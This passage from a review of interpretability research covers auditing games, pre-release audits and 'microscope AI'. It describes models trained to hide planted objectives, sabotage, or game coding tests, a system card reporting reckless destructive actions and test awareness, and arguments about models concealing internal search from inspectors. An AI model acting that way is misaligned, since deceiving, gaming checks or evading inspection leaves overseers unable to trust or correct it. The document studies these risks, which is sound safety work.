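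| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confessing | Average change in success with inside access |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

On the models that were best at hiding, the agent did slightly worse on average with these tools than with chat alone. This matters because auditors mostly want access to a model's internals when they can't trust its answers. The model in the hidden-objective game was also trained on documents, which may have made it one of the easier kinds to inspect.

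Internal inspection still helped in individual cases. One model criticized proposals to regulate AI but treated other kinds of regulation normally. On one version of this model, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and to criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. But two of the text-only tools led to success in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, so finding this fault didn't require internal inspection either.

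Some of the failures seem to come from the agent. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. Despite this direct clue, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable investigator might use the same clue better.

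#### How the fault got there

The difference between documents and conversations raises a wider problem: auditors may be finding traces of how a fault was planted. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 61 small language models in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave each model one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

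They used seven training methods to plant each quirk and adjusted the training so that the models within each group showed the quirk about equally often. The tools' success still varied a lot with the training method, so ease of inspection depended on more than the behavior. The pattern also changed from one quirk, tool and type of model to another.

To give a model a quirk, most experimenters briefly train the finished model on material about that quirk alone. Szablewski and colleagues thought it more realistic to add the quirk during one of the stages of the model's original training, which often made it harder to find. The quirk was much harder to find when they trained a fresh model on the outputs of a model that already had it. They also tried sparse autoencoders, but these provided so little useful information that they were left out of the main comparison. The models had about a billion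 weights, far fewer than the leading systems, but the result is a good reason to distrust a high score in an auditing game that introduces faults in only one way.

#### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoided planting altogether. They collected odd behavior that language models already showed and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain some computer code containing this calculation, with the values $max = 10$ and $min = 2$:

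$$\lfloor \text{random} \times max \rfloor + min$$

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the brackets mean rounding down, so the result is a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the two values $a$ and $b$, leaving the arithmetic the same, it was wrong in only 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" had misled it, which the researchers found and confirmed without looking inside the model.

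The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools would help predict such results. An AI agent read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated how likely the change was to alter the behavior. In some runs it could also use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in words, or an "activation oracle", which is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The researchers chose these tools because they had worked in earlier auditing games.

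None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. The result was the same with agents from three AI companies and after a long automated search for better ways to use the tools. The readouts usually contained references to both the part of the prompt in question and the odd behavior, but hardly ever an explicit statement that one caused the other. For the tool that described activations in words, such a statement appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where there was a real effect.

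Karvonen and colleagues explain why the same tools do well on planted faults. Brief training on a single quirk leaves a concept active in the model even when the conversation has nothing to do with it. An auditor who keeps seeing a secret word in the readouts during a chat about the weather can take that word as a clue. With a natural fault, the cause is usually something already in the prompt, such as the name "max", so the auditor learns nothing new from seeing it in the readout.

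The experiment is limited evidence against looking inside networks. It tested whether tools help explain a known behavior, not whether they help discover one. It covered only tools that read activations and left out attempts to trace circuits through the weights. The agent couldn't change activations to see what happened, because that would come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. The researchers could study only behavior that they could explain by editing a prompt, which is where an auditor least needs access to the network's internals.

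Karvonen and colleagues looked at one of the few published attempts to use an interpretability tool on real faults. In one example, people had already noticed that a model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool pointed to a plausible cause, which was faulty training data where the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. However, Karvonen and colleagues reported that the AI model Claude Opus could guess that cause from a description of the behavior alone.

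### Checks before release

AI companies now audit their own models before release, and much of this work is talking to the model and watching what it does. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations and other test runs, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to judge the results.

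The researcher identified all five correctly without using interpretability tools. The agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its reports because it missed the damning examples among thousands of others. The researcher found those examples by reading the runs with the most worrying scores. This shows behavioral testing can catch a model that sabotages openly. But nobody had trained these models to conceal their sabotage, so the test doesn't cover a deceptive model that behaves well whenever it recognizes an audit.

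Developers report the results of their audits in system cards, documents that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles and with attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence one another. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were wrong.

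Behavioral tests had found the reckless actions. The inspection added information about what went on inside the model, which might help developers decide what to fix. A model that crosses a limit it recognizes has a different problem from one that needs to learn where the limit is. But there is no independent way to check what the model was aware of. Karvonen and colleagues note that the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 use interpretability for several questions of this kind, and that most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

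The most important of these questions for auditing is whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. A model can do so without mentioning it, so the conversation alone may not show it. The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a systematic attempt to measure this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews the record of each automated test, and an AI judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the model's recognition of the test to a concrete choice it made.

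Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, all earlier models. If the readouts are accurate, Mythos 5.2 did something partly because it was being tested in more than two fifths of the tests. Developers would struggle to learn this from its behavior alone.

The figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. In cheema's view, the card also leaves unclear how common this awareness is and gives little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behavior. This makes it hard for readers to judge how much the finding should lower their confidence in the rest of the audit.

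## How microscope AI was meant to work and whether it would be safe

In microscope AI, people want only the knowledge inside a network, so they don't deploy it, whereas auditors look inside a network to decide whether to deploy it.

### From telescope to microscope

The idea goes back to *Visualizing Representations* (2015), an essay that Chris Olah wrote after an internship at Google. One of its examples is a map of Wikipedia, made with a neural network that had learned to turn each article into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar articles. Another algorithm then laid out a sample of the articles as points on a flat surface. Sports, music, films and species took up much of the map. People who study the map learn how the network sorts articles, but also something about Wikipedia. Olah compared this to looking through a telescope, which teaches people a little about the telescope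 but leads to more remarkable discoveries about the stars.

Another picture in the essay, from a network that translated English into French, taught Olah about the network rather than about English. It showed that the network's summary of an English sentence depended mostly on the first word, perhaps because the network was about to produce the first French word.

Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen developed the idea in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), which contrasted two views of what computers are for. People can give a computer a problem and get back an answer, as if from an oracle, or they can use it to find new ways of thinking about the problem themselves.

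Their main example was a tool for designing fonts. A network had learned from more than 50,000 fonts to describe a letter with 40 numbers instead of the 4,096 pixels in its image. To make a letter bolder, the tool adds a little of this list of numbers to the letter's description:

$$v_{\text{bold}} = \bar{z}_{\text{bold}} - \bar{z}_{\text{regular}}$$

Here $\bar{z}_{\text{bold}}$ is the average description of a few bold fonts the user picked, and $\bar{z}_{\text{regular}}$ is the average for a few regular ones. When the tool makes a capital A bolder, it keeps the small enclosed space at the top open. Professional designers often do this to make the letter easier to read, and the network learned the principle from their fonts.

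The tool applies this principle without displaying it, so users have to notice it in the results. Carter and Nielsen wanted interfaces that would make such principles explicit, but thought these were still a long way off.

According to Olah, their thinking deeply influenced microscope AI, and Nick Cammarata coined the term. Evan Hubinger introduced it to many AI safety researchers in November 2019 with *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. By that account, Olah found it odd that people who worried about a race to the bottom in AI had accepted that somebody had to build agents. He agreed that agents would probably be more competitive, but did not think this made building them inevitable. In May 2020, Hubinger included microscope AI among his 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI.

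### The procedure

Hubinger's 2020 version comes down to four steps:

1. People train a model to predict the data that they want to understand.
2. They use interpretability tools to check that the model isn't carrying out any optimization, and they halt if it is.
3. They use the tools to find out what the model has learned about the data.
4. They use this knowledge to make their own decisions.

Suppose researchers want to know why a crop fails in some fields. They train a network to predict harvests from 200,000 records of soil, weather and farming practice. They then study the inside of the network instead of using its forecasts. They find a feature that becomes active when a dry April follows a wet winter on clay soil, and that strongly lowers the predicted harvest. This suggests a cause, which they test in a few fields before advising farmers.

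They need the field test because a network learns patterns in its data that may not hold in the world. Carter and Nielsen mention networks that add a smile to a picture of a face but also make the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs. Someone who read this connection out of the network could mistake a pattern in the photographs for a fact about people. An auditor of the kettle classifier would call its reliance on stoves a fault, but someone using the classifier as a microscope might record the same connection as a discovery about kettles.

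The 2019 account left open whether a person or an automated system would act on what the microscope revealed. In the 2020 version, people make the decisions. The difference matters for safety because an automated system that acted on those findings would itself be a kind of agent.

### Oracles, tools and agents

Olah liked to explain the idea with Google Translate. To translate English into good French, the system must have learned a great deal about how both languages work, but its users see only the translation. A microscope version would be an interface to all of that knowledge. A linguist might use it to study when the system translates "know" as *savoir* and when as *connaître*.

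The differences are easier to see if all the systems work on the same problem, such as treating a disease:

| System | What it does | Who chooses the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers the question "Which drug will help this patient?" | A doctor, relying on the answer |
| Tool | Calculates a dose when a doctor enters the patient's details | A doctor, relying on the calculation |
| Agent | Orders tests and changes the drugs until the patient recovers | The agent |
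| Microscope | Contains knowledge about the disease that researchers can study | A doctor, relying on what the researchers understood |

Hubinger groups oracles and tools together because both are useful for their output. A microscope also has an output, such as a guess at the next word in a text, but people need that output only to train the model.

The boundary between a microscope and an oracle can blur in practice. If the interface to Google Translate let the linguist type in questions and get answers, it would look much like an oracle. For this reason, the AI safety writer Steven Byrnes counted microscopes as one kind of oracle. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he treated the way a system is trained as the more important distinction. When developers train an agent by reward, they shape its knowledge and its outputs together. In self-supervised learning, they train a model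 to predict hidden parts of the data from the rest. This gives them a model of the world, and they can build the interface for questions separately afterwards. Training then never rewards the model for what people see through the interface.

### The case for safety

In the comments on Hubinger's 2019 post, Byrnes said the important safety feature of a microscope was that it doesn't model the consequences of its outputs. A model that never considers how people will react to an output can't choose that output to manipulate them. Agents can't have this feature, since even a robot vacuum has to predict what its motor commands will do. Oracles may or may not have it. Hubinger replied that this was exactly what he wanted from myopia, the property he hoped overseers could check for instead of checking for deception.

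In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes looked more closely at what training rewards. A model that predicts future events could sometimes score well by making its predictions come true. For example, if it announces that a bank will fail, worried customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. But most predictive training uses data that already exists. When a language model guesses the next word of a text, somebody has already written that word, so the guess can't change it. Byrnes calls this postdiction, and it removes the reward for self-fulfilling prophecies unless the model finds a way to tamper with the computer that stores the answer.

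People can bring the problem back by using a model while it is still learning. Byrnes imagines a model that learns to predict share prices while investors secretly read its predictions. When it predicts a rise, they buy, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against shares. The model is therefore rarely wrong when it predicts a rise and more often wrong when it predicts a fall, so over time it stops predicting falls. This happens without any intent on the part of the model or the investors, but it leaves the investors relying on a distorted picture of the market.

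One of Byrnes's remedies is to let the model learn for a while, switch off learning permanently, and only then use it as a microscope. Another is to give the model information about what people did with its predictions, so that it can learn the real reason the price went up.

### Whether training the microscope is safe

Byrnes's argument covers a model that only predicts. Several commenters on Hubinger's post doubted that developers could count on getting such a model. A commenter, Ofer, asked whether the proposal assumed that agents trained by reward were more dangerous than models trained to predict. Olah said yes, because agents could go wrong in many more ways.

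Another commenter, Gurkenglas, defended the distinction by saying that an oracle needs an incentive to give useful answers, whereas a microscope inevitably understands. Ofer replied that a microscope has to be trained too. Training pushes a model to answer "What is the next word in the text?" just as it might push an oracle to answer questions about medicine. In Ofer's view, a microscope differs from other models only in how people use it after training, so calling a model a microscope doesn't make it safe to train at every level of capability.

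A further reply in the thread warned that training at a large enough scale could be dangerous even on an isolated computer. Researchers who studied the weights might be manipulated by what they found, or the model might use the hardware in an unforeseen way to affect the outside world. Developers might also notice such problems later than they would notice a robot's mistakes, which would show up in smaller, weaker systems. The warning is speculative and came without an example, but it does identify a gap in the proposal, because a rule against acting on a model's outputs helps only once the model exists.

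Two readers asked the reverse question, whether people could train an agent by reward, disconnect it from everything it controls, and use it as a microscope by studying what it has learned. Nothing rules this out, and *Understanding RL Vision* later examined the CoinRun agent in much the same way. However, the agent would lack the feature that Byrnes relied on, because it would have learned to choose actions for their consequences. It might apply the same skill to the people inspecting it. If "microscope" describes only how people use a model, any model can be one, so the term is a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

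Gurkenglas suggested limiting what the model knows. Developers could train it on an abstract game such as Nomic, in which players change the rules as they go, and tell it almost nothing about the universe. It couldn't then design an attack aimed at people, who could still learn about AI by studying how it played. Byrnes thought this might be safer but would make the microscope much less useful, since the model would know nothing about the causes of Alzheimer's disease. The model might also learn about the world by observing its own algorithm. Hubinger's 2020 overview describes a less extreme option, STEM AI, which trains a model only on science, engineering and mathematics. Such a model should be worse at tricking people because it has never learned how they think.

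Byrnes had also half-joked about running the training in an underground bunker on encrypted data, then cutting the power and digging up the computer. He pointed out that even this might not be enough, because a model with its own goals could leave something on the hard drive to manipulate the people who inspected it. This is a serious objection to microscope AI, since the model is built to be inspected.

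### Perfect prediction and the malign prior

Hubinger assessed each of his 11 proposals for outer and inner alignment. A proposal is outer aligned if people would be happy with a model that pursued the training objective. It is inner aligned if training produces a model that pursues that objective.

In the 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, Hubinger said that microscope AI was in a sense not outer aligned, because predicting data isn't a goal that does the world any good. This alone is not much of a problem, since the good is supposed to come from the people who study the model. In his written overview, he gives a more worrying reason, Paul Christiano's argument that the "universal prior" is malign.

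The universal prior is an idealized method of prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight:

$$P(\text{data}) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over all programs $p$ whose output begins with the data, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program in bits. A program of 100 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one of 110 bits. The method predicts what comes next by combining the programs' predictions using these weights.

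Christiano argued that some fairly short programs simulate universes, and that intelligent beings could evolve in a few of these. The beings might work out that someone outside their universe was using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe output correct predictions for a long time, and a false one when it would influence a decision in their favor. Until then, the program simulating their universe would predict as accurately as one that never gave deliberately false predictions.

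Nobody can run this method, because it would require running every possible program. Hubinger therefore did not think the argument ruled out microscope AI. Methods that a real computer can run might not have the problem, and interpretability tools might catch it if they did. The argument mainly shows that perfect predictions would not, by themselves, prove a model harmless.

Byrnes considered a version closer to real networks. A model that predicts people well might have to simulate a person who suspects they are in a simulation and tries to break out. The model would then be running that person's plan. Byrnes was mildly optimistic that developers could handle this like other threats from hostile agents, by protecting an AI system early in training and teaching it not to imagine such characters in too much detail.

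### Modelling and optimization

For most of Hubinger's proposals, inner alignment means making sure that any search inside the model serves the right goal. For microscope AI, he proposed allowing no such search. Overseers would stop training as soon as they found any mesa-optimizer, so they would not have to judge whether its goal was good. He saw this as a major advantage, but doubted that anyone could separate optimization from modelling.

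But a good model of the world has to predict the choices of people and animals that try to choose well. Suppose a network learns to predict a courier who always takes the shortest route between eight addresses, which can be visited in 40,320 different orders. The network can memorize the routes in its training data, but for eight new addresses it has to work out something close to the shortest route, which is an optimization problem. It may use computational shortcuts instead of comparing the orders one by one, and it isn't clear how many it can use before its calculation no longer counts as search.

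Hubinger concluded that a "pure" world model would have to exclude questions about the best action, estimate the answers without optimizing, or handle them safely in some other way. Excluding them would leave out much of what people would want to know about companies, governments or evolving diseases.

A reader of *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* argued that difficult discoveries need search too. A model trained on medical textbooks would repeat what people have said about curing Alzheimer's disease. To find a cure, it would have to take many logical steps through a huge range of possibilities, and a search on that scale could turn up solutions with harmful effects nobody had thought to exclude.

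Byrnes answered that training a model to predict can take it beyond human knowledge. If the training data includes a report of an experiment with the result hidden, the model can guess the result better by understanding biology better, even after it has surpassed every biologist. He agreed that such a model would search, but didn't think that made it dangerous, since a program that looks for a word in a document also searches. He later added a note saying he was no longer excited about the approach because he had come to think advanced AI would probably need training by reward.

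By 2021 Byrnes thought that overseers should look for processing that a model carries out because of its expected effects outside the algorithm, rather than for optimization in general. A predictive model may well search through ways to process its data and keep the one that seems most accurate. If its standard of accuracy is slightly wrong, it will make some bad predictions, but it won't try to take over a computer. In the courier example, a search for the shortest route is harmless, but a search for a way to make the courier follow the predicted route is dangerous. Byrnes suspected that training on existing data wouldn't produce the dangerous kind of processing, because a model that did a little of it wouldn't predict any better.

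Hubinger disagreed in the comments. He expected deception to arise mainly because a deceptive model might be simpler than an honest one with the same score, so training could find it without rewarding the deception. Byrnes replied that this made sense for a robot, which needs to plan in the real world anyway, but that a predictor doesn't need such planning and should be simpler without it. Hubinger thought the planning might add no complexity to a model that already represents the world and searches through strategies. Neither had an experiment that could settle this, and Byrnes called his own view a low-confidence hunch.

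Even with an agreed definition, overseers would have to detect optimization before the model started hiding it. Suppose they inspect a model every 10,000 steps of training, and their tools can recognize search only once it is well developed. The model begins to search at step 41,000, the tools could recognize this from step 46,000, and the model starts to hide it at step 48,000. The inspection at step 40,000 happens before the search begins, and by the next one, at step 50,000, the model is already hiding it. Microscope AI therefore doesn't avoid the hardest part of auditing. If the check fails, people will be taking advice from a model that has some control over what they find in it.

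### Finding search inside trained networks

In 2020, the danger of learned search was mostly theoretical, and Hubinger named no tool that could detect it. Since then, researchers have found planning inside several networks whose designers hadn't programmed it.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with an ordinary program that searches through possible moves. The researchers studied how the network chooses a move without the search program. In certain positions, its activations for the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move it chose now. A simple classifier trained on these activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line of play. This is good evidence that the network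 looks ahead, but weaker evidence that it searches in Hubinger's sense, which would involve comparing several possible lines.

The results for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, come closer. The agent had learned from rewards and had no built-in planner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decoded the agent's intended routes from its activations and watched it form and revise them. When they edited a plan inside the network, the agent's behavior changed to match. The agent's planning method resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

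Language models are more relevant to microscope AI because they acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Before the model began the second line of a couplet, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model was planning the ending in advance and choosing earlier words to fit it. Developers had also trained this model to be a helpful assistant, so the experiment doesn't establish whether prediction alone would have produced the planning.

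So researchers have used tools to detect something like optimization where they had good reason to expect it. They knew what a plan looks like in chess, in Sokoban and in a rhyming couplet, and could test for it directly. Hubinger's check would instead require showing that a large model contains no optimization anywhere, including optimization toward goals that nobody has thought of. None of the three studies attempted this. The planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggests that his rule might be too strict to use, since overseers who followed it exactly might have to stop training a model because it planned a rhyme.

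Some researchers would rather build a world model that is separate from any agent from the start than look for that separation afterwards. *Research Agenda* later proposed such "standalone world-models", which would be well structured and easy to interpret. People would use them to find knowledge that could reduce the danger from advanced AI, such as a method for fully understanding other networks.

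## What people have learned from looking inside networks

Even a perfectly safe microscope is of little use unless it teaches people something new. In 2020 there was little evidence that it could. Olah and colleagues mentioned the hope that models would give people better abstractions for thinking about the world. They offered one possible example, "a small success", which was a kind of neuron in InceptionV1 that they hadn't expected to find.

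### Neurons for a change in detail

Spatial frequency describes how fine the detail is in part of an image. Feathers and print have a high frequency, while a clear sky or a blurred wall has a low one. Fifteen neurons in the early layer mixed3a respond when one side of their patch of the image has a high frequency and the other side a low one.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports that many of the photographs that activate these neurons show an object in sharp focus, such as the mesh of a microphone or the head of a hummingbird, against a blurred background. But the neurons also respond to an MP3 player's brushed metal next to its shiny screen, so they don't simply detect the edges of objects.

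The weights show how the network builds these detectors. All fifteen draw on the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine texture and one for coarse, and differ in how they arrange them. In simplified form, a detector that looks for fine detail on the left might compute

$$a = \max(0,\; F_{\text{left}} - C_{\text{left}} - F_{\text{right}} + C_{\text{right}} - 1)$$

where $F$ and $C$ are the activations for fine and coarse texture on each side. If a hummingbird on the left gives $F_{\text{left}} = 2$, a blurred garden on the right gives $C_{\text{right}} = 2$, and the other two are zero, the detector's activation is 3. For a lawn that is in focus everywhere, $F$ is 2 on both sides and cancels out, so the detector stays off.

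The next layer uses the detectors mainly to find where objects end. Eight of the 20 neurons in that layer with the strongest connections to the detectors help detect boundaries. These neurons often respond the same way whichever side of the boundary has the finer detail.

People could learn only by looking inside that the network uses blur to work out where a bird ends, because its output is just a label such as "hummingbird". It is less clear how much they learned about the world. The article points out that photographers already had a word, bokeh, for the look of out-of-focus areas, and that designers of virtual reality already used blur to suggest depth. The surprise was that a network had a whole family of neurons for this cue, and that other networks had similar families at about the same layer depth.

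### A similar neuron in the mouse brain

Neuroscientists had found curve detectors in animals long before anyone found them in InceptionV1. But researchers found high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 first, and Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) later reported a close parallel in mice, in neurons in the first area of the cortex that processes vision (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*).

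The researchers showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons in each animal. Overnight, they trained artificial networks to predict how each neuron would respond to any image. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, after a correction for noise.

They then used these networks in place of the mice to make the image that should activate a given neuron most, with a method much like feature visualization. They also made 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but should each produce at least 85% of the maximum response. The next day they showed these images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than predicted but far more than the control images did.

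For many neurons, one part of the varied images always contained the same pattern, and the other could contain almost any piece of a particular texture. In about three quarters of neurons, the part with the texture had the finer detail. In a simulated test with striped patterns cut to the outlines of birds, 99% of the mouse neurons responded most to an image with a boundary in it. For 39%, the two sides of that boundary differed only in spatial frequency. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, said in a University of Göttingen release that the brain needs such signals to separate an object from its background.

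Ding and colleagues wrote that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors, and suggested that biological and artificial vision might share the feature. The parallel makes it more likely that the neurons in InceptionV1 reflect something general about seeing. But the match isn't exact. The mouse neurons tolerate shifts on one side but not the other, a property that the 2021 article doesn't describe in InceptionV1's detectors. Researchers also don't yet know whether the mouse brain builds these neurons in the same way that InceptionV1 builds its detectors.

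As far as the paper shows, InceptionV1 didn't lead anyone to the discovery either. Ding and colleagues searched for any kind of variation that a neuron tolerates, without assuming that frequency mattered, and the comparison with artificial networks comes in the discussion at the end. The cue was also already known. They cite research showing that people, too, often see the region with finer detail as the object.

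In the mouse study, researchers also learned biology from a trained model. Their findings are well confirmed because they tested the model's predictions in live animals. The artificial network could have introduced a structure that the brain doesn't have, but networks with a different design produced very similar images.

But the researchers learned this by optimizing images for the model's outputs, which are the predicted responses of mouse neurons, rather than by reading its hidden layers or weights. They used a tool from interpretability, but they used the model more as an oracle than as a microscope. They benefited mostly from being able to test as many images on it as they liked. They ran more than 41 million pieces of photographs through the model, more than any experimenter could show a mouse, and only 0.006% were predicted to activate a neuron as strongly as the optimized images.

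### Human chess knowledge inside AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for knowledge that people don't have. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself and plays better than any person. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a program that searches through possible sequences of moves.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first checked whether the network contained ideas that chess players would recognize. They used linear probes, which try to predict the value of a concept from a weighted sum of a layer's activations:

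$$\hat{c} = w \cdot z + b$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations for a position, and $\hat{c}$ is the estimate of the concept, such as whether a player still has both bishops. The researchers fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested the probe on new ones. They also tried probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, to check that any success came from what AlphaZero had learned.

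The probes found many human concepts, at least in part. Most were hard to detect until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then became much clearer. According to a passage from the paper quoted in The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*, the network first learned what the pieces were worth, then quickly learned much basic opening knowledge, and spent hundreds of thousands of steps refining it.

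Some of the errors were informative too. One probe used AlphaZero's activations to predict the score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives to a position. Its largest errors included 12 positions where its prediction was too favorable to White, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's activations may already have reflected the coming capture, while Stockfish's score did not.

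A probe can only look for a concept that somebody has already defined, so McGrath and colleagues recovered existing knowledge. But there were hints that AlphaZero had also learned something else. As it grew stronger, its activations at first matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely, then less closely. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar drift across the layers of a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people don't have, or they may just have dropped information that the network no longer needs to choose a move.

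### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to extract new knowledge. To find concepts without having to define them first, Schut and colleagues compared continuations that AlphaZero's search preferred with ones it rejected.

Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a rejected one. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ that involves few neurons and satisfies

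$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^-$$

at every step. Such a direction represents something that the better plan has more of, for example active pieces. With the inequality reversed, it represents something that the better plan avoids.

This produces many directions, most of them familiar or useless, so the researchers narrowed them down:

1. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to expect about 61% of the points in a match. This favored ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
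2. They checked whether each concept could be taught to another AI system. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves in positions showing the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
3. They kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its direction more accurately than activations from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

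Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
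| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2.

One puzzle shows the difficulty they faced. A grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and only then moved it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, which makes up for the apparent loss of time. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

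The improvement is encouraging, but it's hard to tell what caused it because no grandmasters studied a random selection of AlphaZero's positions for comparison. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, the players may have just started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas anyway. They did test AI students on both kinds of positions, and the students learned much more from the selected positions than from random ones.

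The researchers used the network's internals to choose which positions the grandmasters saw, but the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, which are outputs. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the researchers could describe the concepts only roughly, summing up one as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". So the players may have gained a skill, but not a principle that anyone could write down and pass on. People had also been drawing lessons from AlphaZero's games by hand for years, without access to its activations. The experiment suggests that looking inside the network can help people choose better lessons, and the obvious next test would be to give another group of players randomly chosen positions.

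AlphaZero is an agent that learned from winning and losing games, whereas microscope AI was supposed to be safer because it would use a network that only predicts.

### Why microscopes were expected to lose to agents

Microscope AI could be informative and still lose out to AI systems that act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that systems that only advise people would lose to agents. First, people are slow, so a system that has to wait for their decisions will lose economically to one that doesn't. Second, acting makes a system more capable, because an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to try next and what to spend its computing time on, while a passive system learns from whatever it receives.

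According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah mostly agreed, so he placed most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing. But the post describes two ways microscope AI might still succeed.

Olah hoped that machine learning would come to value understanding as much as benchmark scores, and that much of the field would catalog what existing models had learned instead of building new ones. He thought interpretability could attract researchers who couldn't afford to train the largest models, and that neuroscientists and systems biologists could apply their experience studying circuits in living things.

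The second was a long lead. If interpretability tools were very good and the largest group of AI developers was far ahead of the next, that group could use microscopes for quite some time without falling behind. It might use the time to work out how to make agents safe, or to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.

In his 2020 overview, Hubinger split the question of competitiveness in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team that is ahead could use a method without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the resulting system could do the work people want from advanced AI.

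He was fairly optimistic about the training half of the job. Models such as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had shown that developers could train powerful predictors. Nobody knew how hard it would be to extract what the predictors had learned. The chess study gives some idea of the difficulty, since a team at one of the leading AI companies discarded nearly all the concepts it found and taught 13 to four people.

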